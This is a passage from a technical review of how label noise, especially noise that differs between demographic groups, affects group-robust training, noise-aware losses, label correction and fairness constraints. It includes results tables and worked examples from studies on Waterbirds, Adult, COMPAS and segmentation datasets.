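| END | Examples with uncertain predictions | 82.8% → 81.8% | 82.6% → 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | Misclassified examples, after relabelling | 91.0% → 68.9% | 83.9% → 70.2% |
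| POTER | Examples similar to a reference set | 90.9% → 85.3% | 90.4% → 78.2% |

The methods that rely directly on loss or errors did worst. Group labels may not protect Group DRO, because a developer has to define groups such as "waterbird on land" using recorded classes. With 30% noise, that group would contain about 1,049 mislabelled landbirds and 39 correctly labelled waterbirds, so 96% of its members would be mislabelled.

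END avoids much of the problem by using the model's uncertainty. A model can be confident that a typical landbird is a landbird, even if it is mislabelled, but unsure about a waterbird on land. END lost only 1 point on Waterbirds, though it started about 8 points below the best methods.

KNN-RAD reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 30% noise in Stromberg and colleagues' tests, where the original network had learned from clean labels.

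AFR held up better on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. With 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%, slightly above POTER's 63.1%. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on validation data led AFR to weight examples almost equally, rather than strongly favouring those with high loss as it usually does. AFR also balanced the two classes, which helped because toxic comments are rare.

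### Wrong labels only in the minority

KNN-RAD's relabelling works if most of an example's nearest neighbours have correct labels. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. They flipped labels only for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, with these results for worst-group accuracy:

| Noise rate in the minority groups | KNN-RAD | POTER |
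|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% |

The minority groups make up 5% of the training images, so a 40% noise rate within them means just 2% of all labels are wrong. A developer who checked only the overall noise rate would probably see little cause for concern.

The last row is a weak test of noise-aware training. Above 50% noise, most recorded labels in the minority groups are wrong, so a model that learned the usual label for these images would misclassify nearly all of them. It could do better only by using other information, such as what waterbirds look like in the correctly labelled majority images. The results at 20% to 40% are a better test, because most labels in every group were correct. KNN-RAD still lost a lot of accuracy at those noise levels.

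POTER weights training images using a reference set instead of the model's loss. The reference set consists of the 599 minority images in its clean, group-labelled validation data. These include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. POTER compares each training image with reference images of the same recorded class, using features from a network trained on other data. It then calculates how much the total distance between the matched training and reference data would increase if the image got more weight. The larger the increase, the less weight the image gets. A waterbird on land labelled "landbird" doesn't look like the landbirds on water in the reference set, so it should get little weight.

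POTER doesn't need many reference images. With the original training labels, it reached 89.8% on Waterbirds using about 60 reference images, and 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong. These tests don't show how it would perform if both the training and reference labels were noisy.

A developer with clean minority images could also train on them directly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* reports that DFR, which retrains the last layer on a group-balanced validation set, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds without added noise. Noisy training labels could harm DFR only through the features the network learns. Without a comparison of POTER and DFR under noise, it is hard to know how much of POTER's advantage comes from its weighting and how much from the clean data.

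The same paper's method, GSR, estimates how extra weight on each training example would change the loss of the worst-off groups in its clean set. A mislabelled example can therefore have a high loss and still get almost no weight. However, the 40% noise that GSR withstood was only in the held-out part of the training data that it reweights. The network had learned its features from the rest, whose labels had no added noise.

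### Whether steady losses identify a minority

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) defend high-loss weighting without assuming clean data. They argue that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while minority examples have steadily high ones. A method that repeatedly picks high-loss examples would therefore pick minority examples more consistently than mislabelled ones.

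Wang and colleagues' method, CreDRO, trains several networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Each network trains on a different share of every batch, ranging from the half with the highest losses to the whole batch. To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. They measured how well the networks' uncertainty distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For photographs of house numbers, CreDRO scored 92.2% with 10% noise and 88.9% with 20%. A version that chose examples at random scored 88.7% and 83.8%.

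These results show that high-loss selection can still help detect unfamiliar images when some labels are wrong. They provide little evidence about minorities, because the test didn't compare accuracy between groups or track the losses of individual examples. CreDRO's weighting is also mild, giving an example at most twice its ordinary weight, whereas Stromberg and colleagues tried factors of 5 to 50 for RAD on Waterbirds.

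Some evidence also counts against the explanation. A mislabelled example usually keeps the same wrong label throughout training, so there is no obvious reason for its loss to be erratic. Li and colleagues found that, under DivideMix, most mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10 still had higher losses than clean ones after ten further passes. Ordinary training might produce a different pattern, because the network eventually memorises the wrong labels and the losses on those examples fall. A direct test would be to flip known labels in a dataset with a known minority and record the loss of every example in each pass.

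## Noise rates that differ between groups

Most of the experiments so far flipped labels at the same rate in every group. Jo and colleagues instead confined the wrong labels to the minority groups in a Waterbirds experiment, and real data may often look more like that. In Edinburgh, the standard test missed about half of women's heart attacks and a tenth of men's. When noise rates differ this much, a group-blind method applies one description of the noise to groups that need different ones, and more data can't fix that.

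### One transition matrix for two groups

Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of the people with a certain score have a positive label. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, 30% of true positives have a negative label, and nobody has a false positive label. The share of people with this score who are truly positive is then 60% in group A and 0.6/0.7 = 85.7% in group B.

A developer who ignores groups would use a single miss rate. If the two groups have equal numbers of true positives, that rate is 15%, and loss correction turns the recorded 60% into 0.6/0.85 = 70.6% for everybody:

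| Probability of being positive | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Correction with the pooled matrix | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Correction with each group's own matrix | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The pooled correction reduces group B's error from 25.7 points to 15.1 but raises group A's from zero to 10.6. The total is still 25.7 points, and no method that gives both groups the same probability can make it smaller.

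The pooled correction also distorts decisions. With a cut-off of 50% on the corrected probability, the model predicts "positive" for anyone whose recorded rate is above 42.5%. This threshold is too low for group A, whose labels are right, so people with a true probability between 42.5% and 50% wrongly get a positive prediction. It is still too high for group B, so people with a true probability between 50% and 60.7% wrongly get a negative prediction. Under ordinary training, that range went up to 71.4%. The pooled correction therefore improves decisions for group B but worsens them for group A. It produces more positive predictions in both groups, which lowers both false negative rates and raises both false positive rates. Whether a gap in either rate narrows depends on how many people in each group are near the cut-off.

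Giving the model each person's group membership doesn't solve this. The recorded positive rate is 60% in both groups, and nothing in the noisy labels distinguishes a group where 60% of people are truly positive from one where 85.7% are and many cases were missed. The developer needs some other information about the noise.

Label flips do less harm to decisions when they go in both directions. As long as each group's flip rate is below 50%, Olmin and Lindsten's result for cross-entropy still applies, so a flexible model with enough data makes the right decisions in both groups without any correction. The pooled matrix does the most harm when errors go mostly in one direction, as with missed diagnoses.

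### How symmetric losses reweight groups

Robust losses use no matrix, so they might seem to avoid the problem. But they give less weight to groups with noisier labels. In the proof that symmetric losses withstand uniform noise, the noisy loss is a constant plus a multiple of the clean loss. With two classes and a flip rate of η, that multiple is 1 − 2η. If flip rates differ, each group has its own multiple, so training minimises

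Σ (share of group g) × (1 − 2η_g) × (clean loss in group g).

A group with correct labels has a weight of 1, and a group with 40% noise has a weight of 0.2, so each member of the noisy group counts one fifth as much as a member of the group with correct labels.

The weights matter when one model can't fit both groups. Suppose 100 people have the same features, so the model can't tell them apart. Of these, 60 are from group B and truly positive, and 40 are from group A and truly negative. With clean labels, the model would predict "positive" and be wrong about group A. If 40% of group B's labels are flipped, that group's weight falls from 60 to 12, while group A's stays at 40. The model now predicts "negative" and is wrong about all 60 people in group B. Training with cross-entropy causes the same switch, because only 36 of the 100 recorded labels are positive, so the robust loss gives no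 protection here.

An inflexible model can cause a milder version of this. For example, a rule might have to use one troponin threshold for both sexes, although the upper limit of the normal range is 34 ng/L for men and 16 ng/L for women. If each sex's loss grows with the square of the threshold's distance from that sex's limit, the best common threshold for equal numbers of men and women is 25 ng/L. Flipping 40% of the women's labels at random would move it to 31 ng/L, close to the men's limit.

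If a flexible model can tell the groups apart, or if the same rule suits both, the weights make no difference in theory. The model can minimise each group's loss separately, and multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change where its minimum is. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this result for noise rates that vary between examples. With k classes, an example with noise rate η has weight 1 − kη/(k − 1), and the weighting is harmless if some model has zero loss on clean labels. Otherwise they prove only an upper limit. With two classes, the trained model's clean loss is at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where ρ is the lowest possible clean loss and η_max is the highest noise rate. If ρ is 5% and η_max is 40%, the limit is 25%, so a model could misclassify every member of a 10% minority and still be within it.

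Above 50% noise the weight is negative, so training rewards the model for being wrong about the group.

Dividing each group's loss by its own weight would restore the balance. Loss correction does this automatically when it uses the right matrix for each group. A pooled correction divides every group's loss by the same number, so the one-to-five ratio remains.

### Two sources of the sufficiency gap

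Zhang and colleagues worked out how unequal noise affects the sufficiency gap, which measures whether the same score means the same true probability in every group. With two classes and no false positive labels, their result reduces to simple arithmetic. At a given score, let r_g be the share of group g with a positive label and r the share in the whole population, and let m_g and m be the miss rates. The group's true rate differs from the population's by

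r_g/(1 − m_g) − r/(1 − m) = (r_g − r)/(1 − m_g) + r × [1/(1 − m_g) − 1/(1 − m)].

The first term on the right is the difference in the recorded labels, scaled up to account for missed cases. The second is nonzero only if the group's miss rate differs from the pooled miss rate. The general theorem has the same two terms, with inverse transition matrices in place of the divisions. The sufficiency gap is the average size of their sum over all scores and classes.

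It follows that a score with no gap on the recorded labels also has none on the true labels if the groups' matrices are equal, as shown earlier. If the matrices differ, such a score will nearly always have a gap on the true labels. There are exceptions at particular scores. For instance, flipping labels in both directions at the same rate leaves a true probability of 50% unchanged, so groups with different flip rates still have no gap there.

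Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a model's sufficiency gap is small when its loss is close to the minimum. Ordinary training minimizes loss on the recorded labels, so the better a model fits them, the closer the first term is to zero and the less it can offset the second. A pooled correction doesn't help much either. In the example, it changes a score of 60% to 70.6% for everyone who had it, but the two groups' true rates are still 60% and 85.7%.

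The theorem is not quite exact, because its proof applies the pooled matrix at every score. In the example, if equal numbers from each group have this score, the population's true rate is 72.9%, the average of 60% and 85.7%. The pooled matrix gives 70.6%, because group B has more than half of the true positives at this score, which raises the miss rate there above the pooled 15%. Under the theorem, the gaps would be 10.6 points for group A and 15.1 for group B, but both are really 12.9. The average gap is the same either way, and the two consequences don't depend on the difference.

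### Seven losses under unequal noise

Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks with seven losses on four tabular datasets, after adding noise to the labels of one group only. They balanced the group sizes in training and testing, so differences in size can't explain the results. They measured overall performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, where 0.5 is chance level. For datasets with more than two classes, they averaged AUROC over the classes.

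The tasks and the noise were as follows:

- **Income:** three income bands from US census records of 1.4 million people. Each woman's label had a 75% chance of moving to the next band up, or from the top band to the bottom.
- **Adult:** income above or below $50,000. Of the women with high incomes, 75% had a label saying "low".
- **Law school:** passing the bar exam. Of the White applicants who passed, 40% had a label saying "failed".
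- **Crime:** five levels of violent crime in 1,994 US communities. In communities without a Black majority, each label had a 75% chance of moving to the next level, or from the top level to the bottom.

Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the sufficiency gap, both measured on clean labels and averaged over three runs:

| Training | Income | Adult | Law school | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.731, 0.040 | 0.899, 0.029 | 0.581, 0.108 | 0.741, 0.075 |
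| Forward correction | 0.801, 0.038 | 0.887, 0.024 | 0.436, 0.097 | 0.788, 0.056 |
| Backward correction | 0.794, 0.042 | 0.887, 0.021 | 0.473, 0.100 | 0.711, 0.080 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.730, 0.041 | 0.894, 0.022 | 0.462, 0.099 | 0.739, 0.077 |
| Peer loss | 0.730, 0.030 | 0.899, 0.029 | 0.553, 0.110 | 0.684, 0.069 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 0.731, 0.040 | 0.898, 0.030 | 0.364, 0.061 | 0.662, 0.092 |
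| DMI | 0.590, 0.047 | 0.887, 0.029 | 0.476, 0.088 | 0.406, 0.087 |
| Ordinary, on clean labels | 0.854, 0.003 | 0.919, 0.013 | 0.838, 0.018 | 0.825, 0.046 |

The income dataset is the most informative because it is so large. Under ordinary training, label noise lowered AUROC by 0.123 and widened the sufficiency gap by 0.037. Forward correction recovered 57% of the lost AUROC but removed only 5% of the added gap, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Peer loss removed about a quarter of the added gap but did not improve AUROC. A developer who chose a method by its overall performance would therefore have picked one that barely reduced the gap.

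On the Adult data, backward correction removed half of the added gap and generalised cross-entropy removed slightly less. Both slightly lowered AUROC. Forward correction on the crime data gave the best result of any noise-aware method, removing about two-thirds of the added gap and improving AUROC. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.010 or more for both gaps, which is large compared with the 0.019 difference between them.

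The law school results are hard to interpret. Five of the six noise-aware methods ranked applicants worse than chance, possibly because the missing passes made White applicants look less likely to pass than others. Their gaps were smaller than under ordinary training, but a smaller gap has little value when the ranking is worse than chance. Another method in the same test had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, the same as giving everyone an identical score, and its gap was 0.107, compared with 0.108 under ordinary training.

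It is unclear which matrices the two correction methods used. The paper's description of the experiment indicates that baselines requiring matrices received the true one for each group, but its review of earlier work describes the same methods as ignoring group membership, and the appendix doesn't resolve this. If they used a pooled matrix, the income results show the failure described above in practice. If they used each group's own matrix, forward correction used group membership in this test, and even exact knowledge of each group's noise did not close the gap.

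A second set of tests suggests that forward correction used a single matrix pooled across groups. Zhang and colleagues flipped 75% of women's labels in the Adult data, in both directions, and left men's labels correct. A method given each group's noise rates could reverse the women's labels, leaving only 25% of them wrong. Yet forward correction had an AUROC of 0.539, compared with 0.634 for ordinary training and 0.919 with clean labels. Its AUROC rose to 0.846 when they added their own penalty, which does use each group's matrix. Difficulties in training might also explain the low figure, so this evidence is only suggestive. The other four noise-aware methods need no transition matrix, and none of them brought the gap close to its clean-label level on the income data either.

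The same tests illustrate the hidden weights. With 60% of women's labels flipped, their weight is −0.2, and ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.760. With 80% flipped, the weight is −0.6, and AUROC fell to 0.476. The AUROC of generalised cross-entropy fell from 0.802 to 0.472. Zhang and colleagues chose these extreme noise rates partly because they produce large gaps, so the results may overstate the harm from milder noise.

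The models in the table had an advantage that developers often lack, because Zhang and colleagues chose their settings with clean validation labels. They repeated the test with noisy validation labels and with matrices estimated by confident learning, a technique that compares recorded labels with a model's confident predictions. Forward correction then did worse than ordinary training on the income data, with an AUROC of 0.633 rather than 0.682 and a gap of 0.109 rather than 0.065. The estimated matrix was probably far off, because if three-quarters of women's labels are wrong in the same way, a model trained on them will learn the errors as if they were correct.

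### Naturally occurring label errors

Zhang and colleagues also used four datasets whose wrong labels came from people or automatic processes. The table shows AUROC and sufficiency gap again, with the range across five noise-aware losses:

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | Noise-aware methods | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results of 856 students | Gender | 0.681, 0.050 | 0.667–0.692, 0.055–0.078 | 0.713, 0.050 |
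| CivilComments | Comment mentions an identity or not | 0.929, 0.004 | 0.883–0.928, 0.004–0.013 | 0.936, 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 with human labels | Grey or colour image | 0.984, 0.009 | 0.961–0.988, 0.003–0.008 | not reported |
| Clothing1M | Photograph shows a face or not | 0.961, 0.007 | 0.895–0.949, 0.007–0.009 | not reported |

On the first two datasets, ordinary training on noisy labels produced the same gap as training on clean ones, so there was no noise-induced gap to remove. All five noise-aware methods produced a larger gap on the exam data, but there were so few students that the differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where forward correction reduced the gap from 0.009 to 0.003.

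Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results: the errors depend on more than the true class, which violates the methods' assumptions, and the groups in these datasets may have similar noise. Ordinary training may also have left little room for improvement. On CivilComments, clean labels would have raised its AUROC by only 0.007. Whatever the reason, these datasets are a poor test of the Edinburgh situation, where one sex has five times the noise rate of the other. Only the exam dataset, the smallest of the four, has demographic groups of people.

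### Correcting labels before training

Some methods correct the labels before ordinary training. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six of them on standard datasets, using logistic regression. They added two kinds of group-dependent noise. The first gave members of a "protected" group a positive label with a certain probability, whatever their true class. The second also gave people outside the group a negative label with the same probability. The study compared models trained on the original, noisy and corrected labels.

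Ordering-Based Label Noise Correction (OBNC) restored more of the original labels than any other method. It trains a collection of classifiers on the noisy data, has them vote on each example, and changes the recorded labels with the largest majorities against them. Yet logistic regression trained on the corrected labels had almost the same overall AUROC, and almost the same gap between groups' false positive rates, as when it was trained on the noisy labels.

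One reason may be that the share of labels matching the originals is a poor measure of how well a method corrects noise. Suppose that the protected group is half of the data, one-third of its members are truly positive, and the noise sets 20% of the group's labels to positive. Only 6.7% of all labels are then wrong, so a method that changed nothing would score 93.3%. OBNC's classifiers also learn from the noisy data. If they can recognise the group, they may learn that its members tend to be positive and vote for the wrong labels.

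A clustering method that replaces each label with one common among similar examples gave the smallest gaps, even at the highest noise rates, but lost a lot of predictive performance. Hybrid Label Noise Correction gave the best compromise, improving both AUROC and the gap. It changes a doubtful label only if two very different models agree on the new one. So a group-blind method can sometimes reduce the harm from group-dependent noise. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose the groups and the positive class arbitrarily for datasets that aren't usually used to study fairness, so it is uncertain how far this result extends to real discrimination.

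Later work on label correction has moved away from group-blind methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, observe that existing correction methods aim only at predictive performance. Their version of OBNC can hide group membership from the voting classifiers, and it changes a label only if this brings the groups' rates of positive labels closer together. On fraud data with noise in particular groups and classes, it restored the original labels better than the other correction methods they tested. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, pursue the same goal with a graph that connects similar examples. Equal rates are a questionable target, however, because equalising them introduces wrong labels if fraud really is more common in one group.

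### Unequal noise in image segmentation

In image segmentation, a model labels every pixel, for example as part of a tumour or background. Labelling errors usually occur at the edges, where annotators draw outlines too tightly or too loosely. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested two noise-aware methods on such errors: generalised cross-entropy and bootstrapping, which blends each recorded label with the model's own prediction.

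For 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, they shrank the outlines for some or all of the women and left the men's unchanged. For microscope images of cells, they gave looser outlines to artificially tinted images. For photographs of skin lesions, they used looser annotations for half of the patients with darker skin. The measure is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area that the two cover. Each cell gives the average overlap in per cent, then the gap between groups in percentage points, both measured against the more accurate outlines:

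| Images | Ordinary training | Generalised cross-entropy | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, half of women's outlines wrong | 93.1, 5.5 | 92.3, 6.6 | 92.8, 5.8 |
| Faces, all of women's outlines wrong | 82.5, 21.0 | 82.5, 21.3 | 82.5, 21.1 |
| Cells | 91.2, 4.4 | 91.0, 3.9 | 91.0, 3.7 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7, 19.6 | 80.0, 14.6 | 80.2, 14.7 |

Both methods narrowed the gap for cells and skin lesions, but not for faces. The average overlap for cells and lesions also fell, so at least part of the narrowing must have come from worse results for the better-off groups, untinted cells and lighter skin. The lesion data had a large difference between skin tones before the researchers reassigned any annotations, so some of the 19.6-point gap may not come from the added noise.

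The failure on faces makes sense because generalised cross-entropy discounts only labels to which the model assigns a low probability. If every woman's outline is too small in the same way, the model learns to predict small outlines for women and no longer assigns the wrong labels a low probability. Under ordinary training, the gap rose from 5.5 points when half of the women's outlines were wrong to 17.0 when three-quarters were. This fits the theory for flexible models, in which the damage to decisions is greatest once most of a group's labels for the same kind of example are wrong.

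Parikh and colleagues also discuss subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell the groups apart. If the groups are easy to tell apart, the model may learn the wrong labels for one group without harming performance on the other, which produces a gap. Otherwise, errors may spread to both groups and lower performance overall. Label noise can itself increase separability. As the share of women with wrong outlines rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the network's average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0.

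## Fairness constraints computed on noisy labels

If noise-aware training leaves a performance gap between groups, a developer can try to limit the gap with a fairness constraint. The algorithm then picks the model with the fewest errors among those whose performance differs between groups by no more than a small tolerance. Equal opportunity, a common constraint, requires equal true positive rates across groups. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates.

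Both rates depend on people's true classes, which the developer doesn't know, so in practice the constraint equalises recorded rates. The recorded true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label, right or wrong, for whom the model predicts "positive". The recorded false positive rate is the same share among people with a negative label. Theorems show that such a constraint can ruin a model under some kinds of label noise and can completely undo the harm from the noise under others.

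### What the recorded rates measure

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relate the recorded rates to the true ones. If labels are wrong at random within each class and group, then

recorded TPR = w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the group's true positive rate and false positive rate, and w is the share of its positive labels that are correct.

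If the only label errors are missed positives, every positive label is correct and w is 1. The people with positive labels are then a random sample of the true positives, so the recorded TPR equals the true TPR however many positives the labels miss. If some true negatives have positive labels, w is below 1, and even a perfect model has a recorded TPR of w. Suppose all of group A's positive labels are correct but a fifth of group B's are wrong. A perfect model then has a recorded TPR of 100% for A and 80% for B, so a strict equal opportunity constraint excludes it.

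### When the group with correct labels suffers

In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two groups and two yes-or-no features. A person is truly positive if the first feature is "yes", whatever the second is. Group A has 100 people, all with correct labels. Group B has 400 people, and 70% of its true negatives have a positive label. A perfect rule has a recorded TPR of 100% in group A and 59% in group B (200 of 340), so it fails the constraint that TPRs be equal. Wang and colleagues replace it with a rule that uses only the second feature. That rule has a recorded TPR of 50% in both groups, but its accuracy in group A is 50% instead of 100%.

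The harm to group A comes from pooling its labels with those of a larger, noisier group, and the numbers don't quite support blaming the constraint. Predicting "positive" for everyone also equalises the recorded rates, and it disagrees with 110 recorded labels, while the rule Wang and colleagues chose disagrees with 250. A model trained on the pooled data without the constraint would also predict "positive" for everyone, because positive labels outnumber negative ones for every combination of features. Group A's accuracy would therefore be 50% with or without the constraint.

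A theorem in the same paper gives a better argument. Suppose that two groups have the same distribution of features and true classes, and that the model treats them identically, so its true TPR and FPR are the same in both. One group has correct labels, so its recorded TPR is the true TPR. The other has labels flipped in both directions, so its recorded TPR is w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR, where w is the share of its recorded positives that are truly positive. A constraint that makes the two recorded TPRs equal therefore requires TPR = FPR, which means that the model is as likely to predict "positive" for a true negative as for a true positive. Allowing a small difference between the recorded TPRs helps little. If w is 70% and the constraint allows a difference of 2 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 6.7 points.

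Wang and colleagues tested this on the Adult income data by flipping 30% of women's labels in both directions and leaving men's labels correct. They trained one model without a constraint and one with equal opportunity on the recorded labels:

| | Women, without → with constraint | Men, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% → 96.4% | 92.4% → 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% → 78.1% | 46.8% → 84.3% |
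| Accuracy | 91.6% → 88.3% | 80.4% → 73.0% |

The figures imply that "positive" here means a low income. The constraint narrowed the TPR gap from 4.7 points to 1.8, but mostly by making the model predict a low income for nearly everybody. Men lost 7 points of accuracy even though their labels were right, and predicting a low income for every man would have been only about 4 points less accurate.

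### When an unfair model looks fair

In another example from Wang and colleagues, the two groups' true classes follow different rules. Group A's labels are again correct, and a quarter of group B's labels are wrong in each class. The table compares the best single rule for the recorded labels with the best one that also equalises recorded TPR. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| | Recorded TPR | True TPR | True accuracy |
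|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraint | 100%, 50% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 83% |
| With constraint | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% | 50%, 83% |

A developer who checked the constrained model on the recorded labels would see no gap, although the model actually identifies 67% of positives in group B and 50% in group A. Wang and colleagues warn that a constraint like this might make everyone worse off. Here, group B's results don't change, and the actual gap shrinks from 33 points to 17 and changes direction only because group A does much worse.

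### Putting group noise rates into the constraint

Wang and colleagues propose to correct both the loss and the constraint with noise rates for each group. For the loss, they use the correction by Natarajan and colleagues with a separate matrix for each group. For the constraint, let a be a group's miss rate and b the rate at which its true negatives get positive labels. They then equalise these estimates instead of the recorded rates:

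- estimated TPR = (1 − a) × recorded TPR + a × recorded FPR
- estimated FPR = b × recorded TPR + (1 − b) × recorded FPR

These formulas assume that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true class. That is true of a model that has memorised its training labels, but not of one that has learned anything more about the true classes. Consider a perfect model, equally common classes and 30% noise in both directions. Its recorded TPR is 70% and its recorded FPR is 30%, so the formula gives an estimated TPR of 58%, when the true figure is 100%. The formula in effect applies the noise a second time instead of removing it. The relation from Sharma and Deshpande leads to a version that gives the right answer:

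TPR = [P(positive prediction and positive label) − b × P(positive prediction)] / [P(positive label) − b].

Wang and colleagues use the same assumption to calculate how large a gap in true error rates remains between groups when a model satisfies equalised odds on recorded labels. Their figure is therefore unreliable for models that generalise. They are right, though, that equal error rates on recorded labels seldom mean equal true error rates when noise differs between groups.

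Their alternative to loss correction is group-weighted peer loss. For a member of group g with features x and recorded label ỹ, it is

[ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − α × ℓ(f(x′), ỹ″)] / (1 − a − b),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, f is the model, x′ is the features of one random member of the group and ỹ″ is the recorded label of another. The part in square brackets is ordinary peer loss with its adjustable weight α. Like a symmetric loss, it gives noisier groups less weight, and dividing by 1 − a − b restores their influence. If the two classes are equally common in every group, the expected result with α = 1 is the true error rate minus one half. The developer needs only the sum of a and b for each group, which may be easier to estimate than both rates.

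In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained logistic regressions under equalised odds on data with heavy noise. In the Adult dataset, they flipped 45% of negative and 15% of positive labels for women, and 35% of negative and 55% of positive labels for men. The division therefore multiplies women's losses by 2.5 and men's by 10. The two "COMPAS" tasks use records of US defendants to predict new arrests or violent crime. Each table cell gives the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate, in percentage points, followed by the accuracy. Both are measured on clean test labels, and the corrections use estimated noise rates.

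| Dataset and number of groups | Clean labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Loss correction | Group-weighted peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 0.5, 83.8% | 8.4, 76.1% | 1.4, 76.0% | 1.7, 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrest, 2 | 2.3, 65.2% | 3.0, 60.7% | 0.4, 62.3% | 1.1, 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrest, 4 | 5.9, 66.0% | 12.9, 53.7% | 2.5, 58.8% | 1.4, 57.6% |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 | 0.4, 60.2% | 7.2, 52.2% | 7.8, 55.4% | 0.7, 52.7% |
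| German credit, 2 | 0.7, 74.5% | 2.7, 70.5% | 11.1, 71.5% | 1.6, 70.5% |
| Law school, 2 | 0.6, 90.7% | 2.7, 90.2% | 2.0, 89.9% | 0.6, 90.3% |

Group-weighted peer loss had a smaller gap than the uncorrected constraint in all six tests, and loss correction did in four. But a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap. About 76% of people in Adult have low incomes and 70% of the German applicants are good credit risks, so some of these models may be little more accurate than one that always predicts the most common label. The results with known noise rates are more convincing. Loss correction then reached 81.2% accuracy on Adult with a gap of 1.5 points, and 65.7% on the four-group arrest task with a gap of 0.9.

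Every model in these tests had some constraint, and none combined a corrected loss with an uncorrected constraint. The corrected loss may therefore account for most of the improvement, which would explain how the methods could work despite the faulty formula. Loss correction can also do harm when there is little noise to correct. On Adult without added noise, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 points to 3.5.

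### Noise that a constraint can undo

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that enforcing equal opportunity on biased labels can recover the best possible classifier without any estimate of the noise. In their model, group A's labels are correct, but a random subset of group B's positive examples is labeled negative. The best possible classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both.

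Suppose η is 10% and half of group B's positives are labeled negative. Among the people in group B for whom "positive" is the best prediction, 90% are truly positive, but only 45% are labeled positive. A model trained the ordinary way therefore predicts "negative" for everyone in group B, even if the model is flexible and has unlimited data.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that finds no positives in group B can't find any in group A either. If group B is a quarter of the population, 75 of every 100 people for whom "positive" is the best prediction are in group A and 25 are in group B. Switching them all to "negative" would remove 2.5 recorded errors in group B but add 60 in group A. The best classifier satisfies the constraint, because recorded TPR doesn't change when positives go unrecorded at random, and it makes fewer recorded errors than any other model that satisfies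 it.

In general, if group B's share of the population is r and its miss rate is a, the condition for recovery is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2a) − η] > 0.

If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, this holds for any miss rate below 100%. Blum and Stangl also allow examples from group B to be missing from the data, which makes the condition slightly longer. Sharma and Deshpande show that the condition is necessary and sufficient, and that recovery doesn't require η to be the same for everyone.

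Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, reach a similar conclusion by simulation. They generated labels that were independent of a protected attribute, such as race, and then added biased errors to them. On simulated COMPAS data, fairer classifiers looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels but were more accurate against the unbiased ones. A developer who had only the biased labels would see a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that didn't exist.

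Wick and colleagues' own method adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the squared difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities of a positive label. They compute the penalty on unlabelled data, so wrong labels can't affect it. The penalty is a form of demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. Demographic parity is a reasonable target only if the groups should have equal shares of positives. Wick and colleagues built that assumption into their simulation and accept that it may not hold elsewhere.

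Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use reweighting instead. They assume that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate but had a bias, so that the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones for a given amount of bias. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probabilities.) Under this assumption, training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how much each kind of person counts. For demographic parity, the algorithm repeats three steps:

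1. Train a model and compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
2. If a group's rate is too low, give its positive labels more weight and its negative labels less.
3. Retrain with the new weights.

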